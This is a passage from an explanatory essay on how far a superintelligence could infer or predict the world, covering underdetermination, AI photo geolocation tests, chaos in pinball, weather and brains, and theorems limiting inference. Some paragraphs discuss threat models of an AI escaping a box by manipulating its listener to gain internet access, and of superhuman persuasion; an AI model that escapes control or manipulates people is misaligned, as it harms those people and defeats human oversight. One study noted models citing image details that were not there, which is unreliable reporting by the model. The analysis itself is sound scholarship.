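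Others suggested that a reasoner might get from clues in the light to electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. Shadows show where the lamp or the Sun is, and the colour fringes at the apple's edge depend on how the lens bends light. Titotal replied that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. That seems right for an ordinary webcam, but it is less clear how much a better instrument would reveal.

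Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the reasoner could think of a theory, whether it would rank the theory highly, and whether it could rely on the theory.

Thinking of a theory takes very little evidence. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces about sixty years before Einstein used it for gravity. One of titotal's rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, is close to the thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. A machine that could search a large amount of mathematics might well have general relativity on its list of candidates by the third frame. Yudkowsky claims little more than that in his sentence.

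Titotal has the better argument on this point. To rank the theory highly, the machine would need evidence that favors the theory over its rivals. If every candidate predicts the same video, Bayes's rule multiplies all their probabilities by the same number and leaves their order unchanged, so the ranking would still depend on the machine's initial preference for simplicity.

Whether the machine could rely on a theory depends on the job. Assuming a constant downward pull is enough to catch the apple, and Newton's laws are good enough to reach the Moon. Satellite navigation needs relativity, because the satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. The machine could not work out from three frames which jobs its leading theory would fail at. It would need experiments, which take time and equipment.

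### When the evidence fits more than one answer

The same evidence can fit more than one explanation, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose somebody shows you the numbers 1, 2, 4 and asks for the next. If each number doubles the last, the answer is 8. If the gaps grow by one each time, it is 7. A cleverer person would think of more rules that fit, which makes the problem worse. Seeing the fourth number would settle the choice between these two rules but would leave infinitely many others.

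Underdetermination is often temporary, and a better reasoner could end it sooner by noticing evidence that others had missed. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, scientists were working it out from the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. One of titotal's commenters cited spectra, and the detection of planets from a slight dimming of their star, as examples of how much a superintelligence might do with limited data. Titotal replied that such inferences depend on many experiments on Earth. Both were right, because the light had always carried the information, but nobody could read it until they had burned known elements in a laboratory and looked at their spectral lines.

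In other cases, such as the medieval farmer's meal, the evidence is probably gone for good. A superintelligence could say what farmers in that region usually ate, and how confident it was, but not what this farmer ate. That counts against the physics-limited version of the claim but not the human-relative one, since people cannot recover such facts either.

Chollet made a more sweeping objection in his 2017 essay. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method does better than random chance across all possible problems. Three coin flips show why the theorem is true. They can come out in eight ways, and every rule for predicting the third flip from the first two, such as "the third flip will match the second", is right in four of them.

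Yudkowsky answers, in the reply that MIRI published, that the theorem gives every sequence equal weight and the real world does not. Someone who thought all sequences equally likely would still put the chance of heads at 50% after seeing a coin land heads a thousand times. He compares this with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails the chance of heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips, although it starts with no information about the bias. If the coin is fair, the rule predicts almost as well as assuming 50% from the start.

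Laplace's rule still ignores the order of results. If heads and tails strictly alternate, its estimate for heads settles at 50%, while a person soon sees the pattern. A Solomonoff inductor would learn any pattern that a short program could produce. So some methods can be more general than others in a world with regularities, even if none is best in every conceivable world. Yudkowsky adds that people can work on the Moon, where no human ancestor lived, because learning from past experience still works there.

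This answers Chollet's argument by showing that the theorem sets no useful limit on intelligence in our universe. But it doesn't show that a reasoner could become nearly omniscient, because simple laws can govern a world full of arbitrary detail. A reasoner might learn every law of chemistry from a few well-chosen experiments and still not know what is in a particular fridge.

### Decoding messages in practice

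In June 2022 a LessWrong member tried to test the premise of *That Alien Message* by posting a binary file with a cover story about a friend at NASA. Readers had about two weeks to describe the process that had generated the file. They could work together, and they solved it in two days.

One participant saw that the file made sense as a list of 2,095 numbers in the standard 64-bit format for decimals. Others noticed that numbers often came in pairs such as 1.15 and −1.15, and that some were exactly half of an earlier number. The winner then found the rule that generates the list. It starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a program works along it, taking two numbers x and y at a time. Normally the program adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end of the list and moves on two places. If either number is larger than 2, ignoring its sign, the program instead adds half of x and moves on one place.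 The winner's program is only a few lines long and reproduced the file exactly.

The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence but thought the puzzle was too easy. The number format was a human standard that no alien would have used. The file also contained every number the process had produced, whereas a real observer would see a few measurements of a much larger system. The organiser wrote that it would have been trivial to make the task nearly impossible by posting the output of a cryptographic random-number generator. A short program can produce such a file, yet it looks like noise to anyone without the key.

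In a related challenge, a sceptic on the forum posted an unlabelled file that simulated the output of an alien sensor. A participant worked out that every seventh bit was an error check, that the brightness values were 24 bits long and that the pixels alternated between colours. This let them recover a recognisable photograph of a bismuth crystal. They learned no physics from the picture, however, and said that their compressed version of the file would contain no useful representation of the crystal itself.

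In an art project called *A Sign in Space*, people also found the structure in a signal long before they understood its meaning. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a staged alien message. The artist Daniela de Paulis, who created the project, and her team had ruled out any message based on language. An online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw radio signal in ten days, according to a European Space Agency account quoted by Slashdot. It took about a year for a father and daughter to work out that its five clusters of dots showed five amino acids.

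Structure may become even easier to find. Science News' *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* describes a method that looks for order in a string of bits and could reveal the number and size of a message's dimensions. But solving *A Sign in Space* also required knowing what an amino acid is. None of these tests involved a superintelligence, and people designed all the messages, so they are better evidence of which parts of the task are hard than of what the best possible reasoner could do.

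### Finding a place from a photograph

AI systems have already surprised people with how much they can infer from a picture. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tested o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, on the task from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View image was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had reported that o3 could identify a Californian beach from an unremarkable photograph, and she shared her long prompt with him. He used five pictures, one from Street View and four from his own unpublished photographs. To prevent cheating, he removed the hidden location data and flipped the images left to right. He also added a sixth picture, of a house.

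| Photograph | o3's first guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain on the Texas–New Mexico border | Llano Estacado, a plain that spans both states | Right region; a more exact guess was about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country, near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km | Right |
| College dorm room in northern California | Ohio State University | Wrong place, but right about the date (2000–2007) |
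| Close-up of a lawn in Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest | Wrong, as were the next two guesses |
| Close-up of brown water in the Mekong, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi | Wrong; the Mekong came fourth |
| Bonus: the house in Westland | Richfield, Minnesota | Wrong |

The Nepal answer shows how precisely 20 bits can specify a location. A circle with a radius of 8 km covers about one part in 740,000 of the Earth's land, so picking it out takes between 19 and 20 bits if every place is equally likely. Naming the Llano Estacado takes about 11 bits. But photographers do not visit every place equally often, and a reader suggested that someone planting a joke flag on a Himalayan slope was probably near Everest anyway. Alexander doubted that o3 found the location this way, since its written reasoning followed the trail through Gorak Shep. Still, a good reasoner should use such background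 knowledge, which can reduce the number of bits it needs from the photograph.

One extra fact improved o3's answer on the Mekong picture. O3 had ranked the Mekong lower because dams upstream now trap silt and have made the water less brown. When Alexander reran the test and told o3 that the photograph dated from 2008, it ranked the Mekong first, although it chose a stretch hundreds of miles too far downstream.

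Readers got more uneven results, which Alexander collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader tried ten photographs. O3 came within about 3 km on four of them, including a Costa Rican resort, which it named exactly. It missed three by more than 3,000 km, including one of central Illinois that it placed in Japan. The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist spots, where people take a lot of pictures, and Alexander found this the most useful rule of thumb. It fits his own results, since people photograph the trail to Everest far more often than a suburban street in Michigan.

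Alexander had wondered whether watching o3 was like being a chimpanzee who sees a helicopter. He was slightly reassured, because it seemed to use clues that people can understand, such as vegetation and the colour of the sky. Strong human players were also nearly as good. The software developer Simon Willison reported that o3 narrowly beat one of them over five rounds, though its guess was closer in only two of the rounds.

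Newer models do better. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the company's two best models estimated where 6,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr were taken, without using tools or image search. Their median errors were 37 and 47 km, and each placed about 23% of the photographs within 1 km of the right spot. The top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 km, although they were locating Street View scenes that they could pan around and move through. Anthropic concluded that its models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. Postma and Ramalho tested that claim for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026). They found big improvements but judged that humans "remain key".

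People did slightly better than models when both were tested on the same images. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three elite players, one of them the 2025 world champion, on 500 Street View scenes. Georgia Tech, where the researchers work, reported that the best model named the right country 90% of the time and the players 96%. The test used older models than Anthropic's. The models were much worse at explaining their answers, and sometimes cited details that were not in the picture. That makes even a correct guess harder to rely on, because people cannot check what it is based on.

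Anthropic also removed pictures that it considered impossible to locate, including extreme close-ups, so its results do not show whether the newer models could do better than o3 on a photo of a few blades of Michigan grass.

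## How far ahead can any mind predict the world?

A close-up of a lawn may contain too little evidence to show where the photographer was standing. Forecasting has the further problem that measurements can reveal a lot about tomorrow but almost nothing about next month. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so detailed forecasts fail after a limited time no matter who makes them. This limit refutes the literal version of near-omniscience, and the physics-limited version needs a larger exception for it than it first appears to. It is a much weaker objection to the human-relative version, since people face the same limit.

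### Why better measurements buy so little time

Suppose a forecaster measures the present state of a system with a small error, δ₀. If the system is chaotic, her error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, that happens at the time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

T is the prediction horizon. The starting error appears only inside a logarithm, so even a large reduction in it adds little to T. Suppose errors double every day and the forecast is useless once they have grown a thousandfold, which takes ten days. Instruments 1,000 times more precise would extend the horizon to 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 30. A 100-day forecast would need instruments about 10²⁷ times more precise than the original ones.

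A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments and find mistakes in her equations, but each thousandfold reduction in error would extend her forecast by only ten days. Laplace's intellect avoids this problem because it has perfect data, so δ₀ is zero. Heninger and Johnson reply to Laplace that exact laws are not enough for a forecaster whose data are only approximate.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

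Heninger (2023) illustrates the limit with a simplified game of pinball. A ball rolls without friction among three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. The player wants it to bounce between them for as long as possible.

Two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, bounce off at slightly different angles, and keep separating until they reach the next disk. If R is the radius of a disk and L is the gap between disks, each bounce multiplies the distance between the balls by at least 2L/R, which here is 5. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. By then one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses completely. Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely extends the prediction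 by only about four bounces, since 5⁴ is 625.

Better instruments cannot extend the forecast forever, because of the uncertainty principle. Fixing the ball's position more precisely makes it more likely to drift off line before it reaches the next disk. Even the best compromise between uncertainty in position and this drift leaves some error.

Heninger sets the smallest possible starting error at the width of an atom, which is too pessimistic for something as heavy as a pinball. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, the physicists Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated that the best compromise between uncertainty in position and in momentum for a billiard ball is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about two million times smaller than an atom. Their formula gives about 20 bounces for an 80-gram pinball rolling at one metre per second between Heninger's disks. The limit in principle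 is therefore nearer 20 bounces than 12, though vibrating atoms and air currents would probably end a real forecast sooner. The correction does little harm to Heninger's argument, because a starting error millions of times smaller adds only about eight bounces.

Simulating the ball with quantum mechanics would not help either. Heninger explains that the cloud of possible positions spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error. If the cloud starts the size of an atom, then after about a dozen bounces the simulation would give the ball some chance of being almost anywhere on the board, but would not predict where a player will see it.

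Albrecht and Phillips used their formula to estimate how many collisions it takes in other systems before quantum uncertainty affects what gets hit next. In billiards, it takes about eight. Bumper cars need about 25, because they are wide and close together, so each collision magnifies the error less. For molecules of air or water, the number is less than one. The physicists conclude that the randomness in gases and liquids is entirely quantum in origin, and argue that the same is true of every successful everyday use of probability.

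Their example of a coin toss is less convincing. Nerve signals vary in timing by about a millisecond, which they attribute to the random motion of water molecules. They calculate that this variation shifts the coin by half a turn, but the speeds and coin size they assume imply about 640 turns a second. A real coin spins a few dozen times a second, so the same variation would shift it by only a few hundredths of a turn. They call the calculation a plausibility argument and admit it probably leaves out significant factors. Even if they are right, the uncertainty applies only before the toss. Once the coin is in the air, a fast camera and a computer could work out how it will land.

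### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to predict. The idea of a two-week limit on forecasts goes back to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this history and notes that people often credit the limit to Edward Lorenz, who made the butterfly effect famous.

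In 1969, Lorenz added a reason to think that a limit might hold however good the measurements were. In the formula above, more precision always extends the forecast. But small swirls in the air change faster than large ones, so errors at the smallest scales grow the fastest. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to large ones, half that time to spread from small systems to medium-sized ones, and that the time keeps halving at each smaller scale. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never exceeds ten even if the first error is infinitely small. Researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

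Recent estimates put the limit of weather forecasting at a little over two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite a study in which cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In detailed simulations, errors stopped growing after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) states that no model, whatever its design or training, can skilfully forecast individual weather systems once the initial error has grown as large as the weather's normal variation. This rule is almost true by definition, and it doesn't specify how long the error takes to grow that large.

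AI weather models have reopened that question. A typical one is a neural network that learns from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather how the atmosphere changes over the next 6 to 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, it runs again on its own output. These models beat the best physics-based ones on many measures, although by one earlier estimate, forecasting from data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the past for a day closely resembling today. Neural networks work differently, so the estimate doesn't apply to them, and proofs that something is impossible may likewise apply to only one method.

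Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to search for starting conditions that would have produced better forecasts. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, traced the errors back through the network and adjusted the starting conditions slightly. Repeating this many times cut the ten-day error by an average of 86%. For 61 of the start times, they used 32 days of later weather to make the adjustments, and the forecasts then showed useful skill for 27.5 days. They argue that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for 30 days or more.

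But Vonich and Hakim could find those starting conditions only because they knew the later weather. Someone who has watched a pinball bounce 20 times could also work out a very precise starting position that reproduces its path, but that would not help her predict the next ball. When Vonich and Hakim used only the first 14 days of later weather to find the starting conditions, the errors from day 15 grew much as they do early in an ordinary forecast. Hindsight seems to have put the model close to the true weather on day 14, which a forecaster could also have done by waiting two weeks and starting the forecast then.

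Some of the improvement seems to come from correcting real mistakes in the starting data. The adjusted conditions also helped a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, though they cut its four-day error by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. On average, the adjustments strengthened tropical air circulation, which other evidence suggests the original data understate. Vonich and Hakim do not yet have a way to find such corrections in real time.

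Another reason for doubt is that these AI models lack the real butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They trained 12 identical networks on different samples from a toy atmosphere with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. Networks that received only the large variables, at long intervals, forecast them well, and tiny errors grew slowly. In networks that received everything, errors grew explosively, as expected, but the forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern, with skill lasting 9.3 days when it moved forward 24 hours at a time and 2.0 days when it moved one hour at a time.

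Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained models to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing should make this practically impossible, much as nobody can unstir milk from coffee, yet one model stayed useful 6.5 days into the past. The models apparently learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The clearest case was NeuralGCM, whose errors at scales of about 400 km started more than ten times smaller than a physics-based model's and stayed smaller. The study tested only one start date, in June 2021.

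A model that lacks fast-growing errors cannot show that the real atmosphere lacks them too. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched real weather, so small-scale errors may affect large-scale patterns less than Lorenz thought. They could be right, and the two-week limit is less certain than it seemed a few years ago. But even with a limit of 30 days, next summer's storms would be impossible to forecast now.

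### What stays predictable

Chaos ruins detailed forecasts sooner than it ruins forecasts of averages. In Paris, July 2040 will almost certainly be warmer than January 2040, because the difference depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis, not on today's weather. Climate projections likewise describe how the range of likely weather shifts when something such as the amount of carbon dioxide changes. Heninger and Johnson agree that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion, and that a superintelligence might do it better.

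Statistical forecasts can fail as well. Heninger and Johnson describe chaos in which the averages themselves change unpredictably, as if a casino kept secretly replacing its roulette wheel with one that had different odds. Other systems can settle into one of several patterns depending on tiny differences at the start, and each pattern has its own averages. A forecaster might know all the patterns and still not know which one to expect. Some regularities can remain even then, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is spread between large and small swirls. A superintelligence might find others that people have missed.

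Predicting averages in a changing world also requires the right kind of model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that AI models trained on simplified data may be better at predicting next week's weather than long-term climate. In simple tests, models with missing variables failed to reproduce how a system responds to outside influences.

### Are people unpredictable in principle?

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, even for a mind with unlimited computing power. If they are right, a superintelligence could not plan a conversation by simulating someone's brain and testing thousands of sentences on the copy, because the copy would soon diverge from the original.

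*Chaos in Humans* (2023), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, reports that chaos certainly occurs in parts of nervous systems. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and humans. Below nine flashes a second, each flash produced the same response. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic but becomes rhythmic when the rabbit smells something familiar.

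The evidence on whole brains is weaker. Scalp electrodes show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic or just noisy. AI Impacts found the answer "less clear than we had hoped". To make behaviour unpredictable in principle, chaos would have to amplify atom-sized uncertainty through every level from molecules to cells to networks. If any level averaged out the disturbances from below, the uncertainty would not reach behaviour. AI Impacts thinks amplification through every level is likely in at least some parts of the brain some of the time, but has not shown that it happens.

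Computer simulations show how quickly a disturbance might spread through the brain. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, researchers switched off all other randomness in a simulated piece of brain tissue and added one extra nerve impulse. The activity soon diverged from that of an otherwise identical run. In *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, which simulates 3.5 million neurons, one extra impulse in the visual cortex affected every modelled area within 50 milliseconds.

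Other models suggest that brain activity may not be chaotic. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* treats brain activity as a chain reaction in which each impulse triggers, on average, a certain number of others. If that number is below one, as when ten impulses trigger nine and those trigger about eight, the disturbance dies out. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* presents a model of the visual cortex that is chaotic when feedback is weak and settles into a stable rhythm when feedback is moderate. Such models are hard to choose between by experiment because nobody can restart a living brain from the same state. *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* notes that researchers can measure chaos with some certainty only in a simulation, where they control the noise and the starting conditions.

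Even a chaotic brain could produce predictable behaviour. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, reported on a model in which individual neurons fire irregularly but their average activity over time carries reliable information about where an object is. One of the researchers said that whether real brains are chaotic is "still a debate". Wang, in *A week in the life of the human brain*, describes recordings from inside the brains of 20 people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted what they were doing, with chaotic bursts when they switched activities. If that pattern is general, these switches may be the hardest part of behaviour to forecast.

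The evidence that chaos limits forecasts is good for individual nerve impulses but much weaker for decisions. A friend can predict that you will refuse a second helping without knowing what your neurons are doing. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that rules of thumb can predict behavior in this way, but argues that they may be close to the best anyone can do, just as historical averages predict the weather better than a detailed simulation does far enough ahead. On this view, a superintelligence might be only somewhat more persuasive than the best human manipulators.

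That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A persuader doesn't need to know exactly what someone will say in an hour, because she can listen to each answer and adjust. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that many people are already good at manipulating others without simulating their brains. Chaos is a reason to doubt that a single conversation could give anyone perfect, lasting control of a person, but we can infer little from it about how much better than a human a persuader could be.

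In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the stronger claim that machines will never match human intelligence, because mathematics cannot model complex systems such as the brain well enough for a computer to reproduce what those systems do. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport replied that they had shown at most that the task is impractical with today's mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model anyway. AI weather models support his second point, since they forecast a complex system better when their training data leave out much of its detail. Intelligence also does not require copying a particular brain, which may be impossible. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay added that if chaos does something useful in the brain, a computer could probably get the same benefit from a random-number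 generator.

### Getting what you want without a forecast

Heninger also argues in the pinball essay that a player who cannot predict what will happen "cannot plan a strategy" that works consistently. Yet there are expert pinball players, and people farm, sail and run companies in a world full of chaos. Heninger anticipates this objection and answers that experts keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board. This concedes that the limit on predicting 12 bounces does not limit a player's score.

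An agent can also remove chaos by making frequent, rough corrections as errors appear. If a robot could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce and return it to within a tenth of a millimetre of a chosen path, the error would grow fivefold, to half a millimetre, before the next correction. The robot could keep this up for thousands of bounces. To forecast just 20 bounces without touching the ball, it would have to measure the starting position with an error about 10¹⁴ times smaller than the final error it could accept, which nobody could achieve.

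AI Impacts points out that this method works only if the controller can act faster than the errors grow and can push on the things that the chaos amplifies. A robot beside a pinball table meets both conditions. Controlling every detail of a brain would require microscopic interventions at precise points inside the skull, more than once a second. The controller must also keep making corrections, because the system will drift again once they stop.

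Weather control shows how hard this can be in practice. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* recounts that in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the engineer Vladimir Zworykin proposed first to predict the weather and then to control it. In 1947 an American project dropped 80 kg of dry ice into a hurricane that forecasters expected to stay at sea. The storm turned 130 degrees and hit Georgia. Later researchers doubted that the dry ice was responsible. Without a good forecast of what would have happened anyway, it is hard to tell whether an intervention worked. Control can replace long-range prediction, but it still requires short-range prediction and an intervention strong enough to change the outcome.

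The chaos argument works best against long plans that are not corrected along the way. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events ending in factories that kill everyone. No mind could plan that whole chain from the first sentence, because some link would depend on chaotic details. An AI that used the same conversation to get an internet connection, and then responded to whatever happened next, would not have this problem.

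A more moderate argument is that intelligence matters less as the time horizon gets longer. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose decisions play out over longer periods. They infer that people aided by narrower AI could compete with a superintelligence at long-term planning. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains in chaotic settings, but doubts they fall close to zero. Voters and boards also choose leaders for qualities such as charm, which could explain the Swedish data.

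### What is left of near-omniscience about the future

How far ahead anyone can see depends mostly on the system, because errors grow at very different speeds.

| System | Time for a small error to double | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Connected neurons in a guinea pig's brainstem | 5–10 milliseconds | AI Impacts |
| Human brain during an epileptic seizure | 0.3–0.5 seconds | AI Impacts |
| Global weather, as simulated by GraphCast | About 1 day | Vonich and Hakim |
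| Slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle | Probably over 100,000 years, if it is chaotic at all | AI Impacts |

The physics-limited version of the claim already makes an exception for quantum precision. Chaos extends that exception from single atoms to next year's hurricanes and whatever depends on them, such as which harvests fail or which ships sink. To keep the claim, a defender must exclude a large share of the particular events that people would most like to know about in advance. Near-omniscience about the future would then mean knowing the odds as well as anyone could, along with the details of whatever is stable or near in time.

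Nobody knows how much of the error in human forecasts of wars, elections and markets is unavoidable and how much comes from poor reasoning or missed evidence, though forecasting contests between people and AI give some clues. A superintelligence could recognise sooner than people do which parts of a problem are unpredictable, and choose a plan that does not depend on them.

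## Which questions can no reasoner answer, however intelligent?

Chaos limits forecasting because measurements are imperfect. Other questions would be unanswerable even for a reasoner that had every relevant fact, either because any answer it gave would be wrong or because finding the answer would take more steps than any computer could carry out. These limits refute the literal version of near-omniscience and add mathematical exceptions to the physics-limited version. Like chaos, they are a much weaker objection to the human-relative version.

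### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Turing's 1936 theorem, which is also why nobody can compute Solomonoff induction exactly, rules out a program that can always tell which will happen. The proof supposes that such a program exists and uses it to build another program that it gets wrong:

1. Suppose that a program called Checker can read any program and its input, and always reports correctly whether that program would eventually stop.
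2. Write a second program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and asks Checker whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
3. If Checker answers "it stops", Contrary loops forever. If Checker answers "it runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. Whatever Checker reports about Contrary, Contrary does the opposite.

So Checker cannot exist. A cleverer programmer could not get round this, because the proof assumes nothing about how Checker works.

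The theorem does not make any particular program impossible to understand, though. A program could search for positive whole numbers satisfying aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some whole number n above 2, and stop only if it found them. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the 17th century that no such numbers exist, but nobody could be sure the program would run forever until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat right in the 1990s. Engineers also avoid the problem by writing programs that are easy to analyse, such as one that repeats a simple step exactly ten times. A checker that answers "I don't know" for some programs can be right about all the others.

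### Predicting yourself and your equals

A similar argument shows that a machine can't always predict its own answers. Suppose someone asks a machine whether its next answer will be "no". If it answers "no", the right answer was "yes", and if it answers "yes", the right answer was "no", so it will be wrong even if it can read its own code.

People can also make a prediction about themselves false if they hear it first. Suppose someone is determined to raise whichever hand a machine does not name. Every prediction the machine announces will then be wrong, even if it could have predicted correctly in secret. Most people are less contrary, and a forecaster can often allow for their reactions. For example, suppose a road would have a 30-minute delay without a forecast, and each minute of delay in the forecast keeps enough drivers at home to cut the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of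 20 minutes then cuts the delay by 10 minutes, to 20, and so comes true.

Opponents of equal ability are harder to predict. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. They cannot both be perfect predictors, because then both would win every round. If each tries to simulate the other, it has to simulate an opponent who is simulating it, and so on without end. If both play as well as possible, they choose at random and each wins half the time. A superintelligence would probably beat a person who picked by habit, but a person who secretly flipped a coin could win half the rounds on average.

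### At most one all-knowing device

David Wolpert, one of the discoverers of the "no free lunch" theorem that Chollet cited, turned puzzles like these into general theorems. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) uses the term "inference device" for anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls part of the universe that contains it. The device has a setup, X, which includes the question somebody asks it, and a yes-or-no answer, Y. Both depend on u, the complete history of the universe.

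The device can infer a quantity Γ, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow, if it can reliably answer the question "Will it have this value?" for every possible value. More exactly, for each value γ there must be a setup x such that, in every possible history u where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is "yes" if Γ(u) = γ and "no" otherwise.

Wolpert proves that every device fails on at least one yes-or-no question, which is essentially whether its own answer will be "no". Programming the right answer into the device in advance would not help, because giving that answer would make it wrong. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" even about a deterministic universe, since no intellect inside it could reliably predict everything.

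He also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if the setup of one doesn't limit the setup of the other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example with two people. Somebody asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong, however intelligent they both are.

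The result that bears most closely on omniscience is that no two devices can each work out what the other would answer under every possible setup. There can therefore be at most one "universal" device, which can work this out for all the others and can also infer every quantity under consideration. Wolpert jokingly calls this a "monotheism theorem".

The joke overstates the theorem, which allows one universal device but doesn't show that one exists. Even a universal device would be unable to answer some question about itself. Wolpert also treats a machine at two different moments as two devices, so a machine could be universal at only one moment. It would also need infinitely many possible setups, which rules out any finite computer. Similar limits apply to power. If control means both forcing an outcome and knowing what it will be, no device can fully control itself, and two independent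 devices cannot fully control each other.

These theorems need very few assumptions. They do not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. But they apply to devices that are part of the universe, and they set a very high standard, that the answers be guaranteed correct. Wolpert also scores devices that are only sometimes right, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection. In a simple case where each of two independent devices has two equally likely setups, the product of their scores for predicting each other cannot exceed 1/4. Both could score 1/2, which means being right three-quarters of the time. Wolpert accepts that his limits often don't matter, since people usually want answers to particular questions, and for any one quantity there is some possible device that can infer it.

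### When the answer is there but takes too long to find

Suppose somebody multiplies two huge primes and tells you the result. Only one pair of primes gives that product, so you have enough information to identify them, but you may have no practical way to find them. Wolpert uses this example to criticise theories of knowledge in which anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. It also shows why having enough evidence does not guarantee near-omniscience.

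Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. It is in NP if some method can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes longer.

Suppose a host has 400 possible guests and a long list of rules, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". Checking a guest list against the rules is easy, but each person is either invited or not, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible lists, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Some methods are faster than trying every list, but the steps required by every known method still grow exponentially with the number of guests in the worst case. Puzzles of this kind are "NP-complete", which means a fast method for them would give a fast method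 for every problem in NP.

Faster computers help surprisingly little with a search that doubles in size with each added guest. If a computer can try every possible guest list for 60 people, one 10³⁰ times faster could do so for about 160 in the same time, because each doubling of speed adds one guest and 10³⁰ is roughly 2¹⁰⁰. If the number of steps grew only as the square of the problem's size, the same speedup would allow problems 10¹⁵ times larger.

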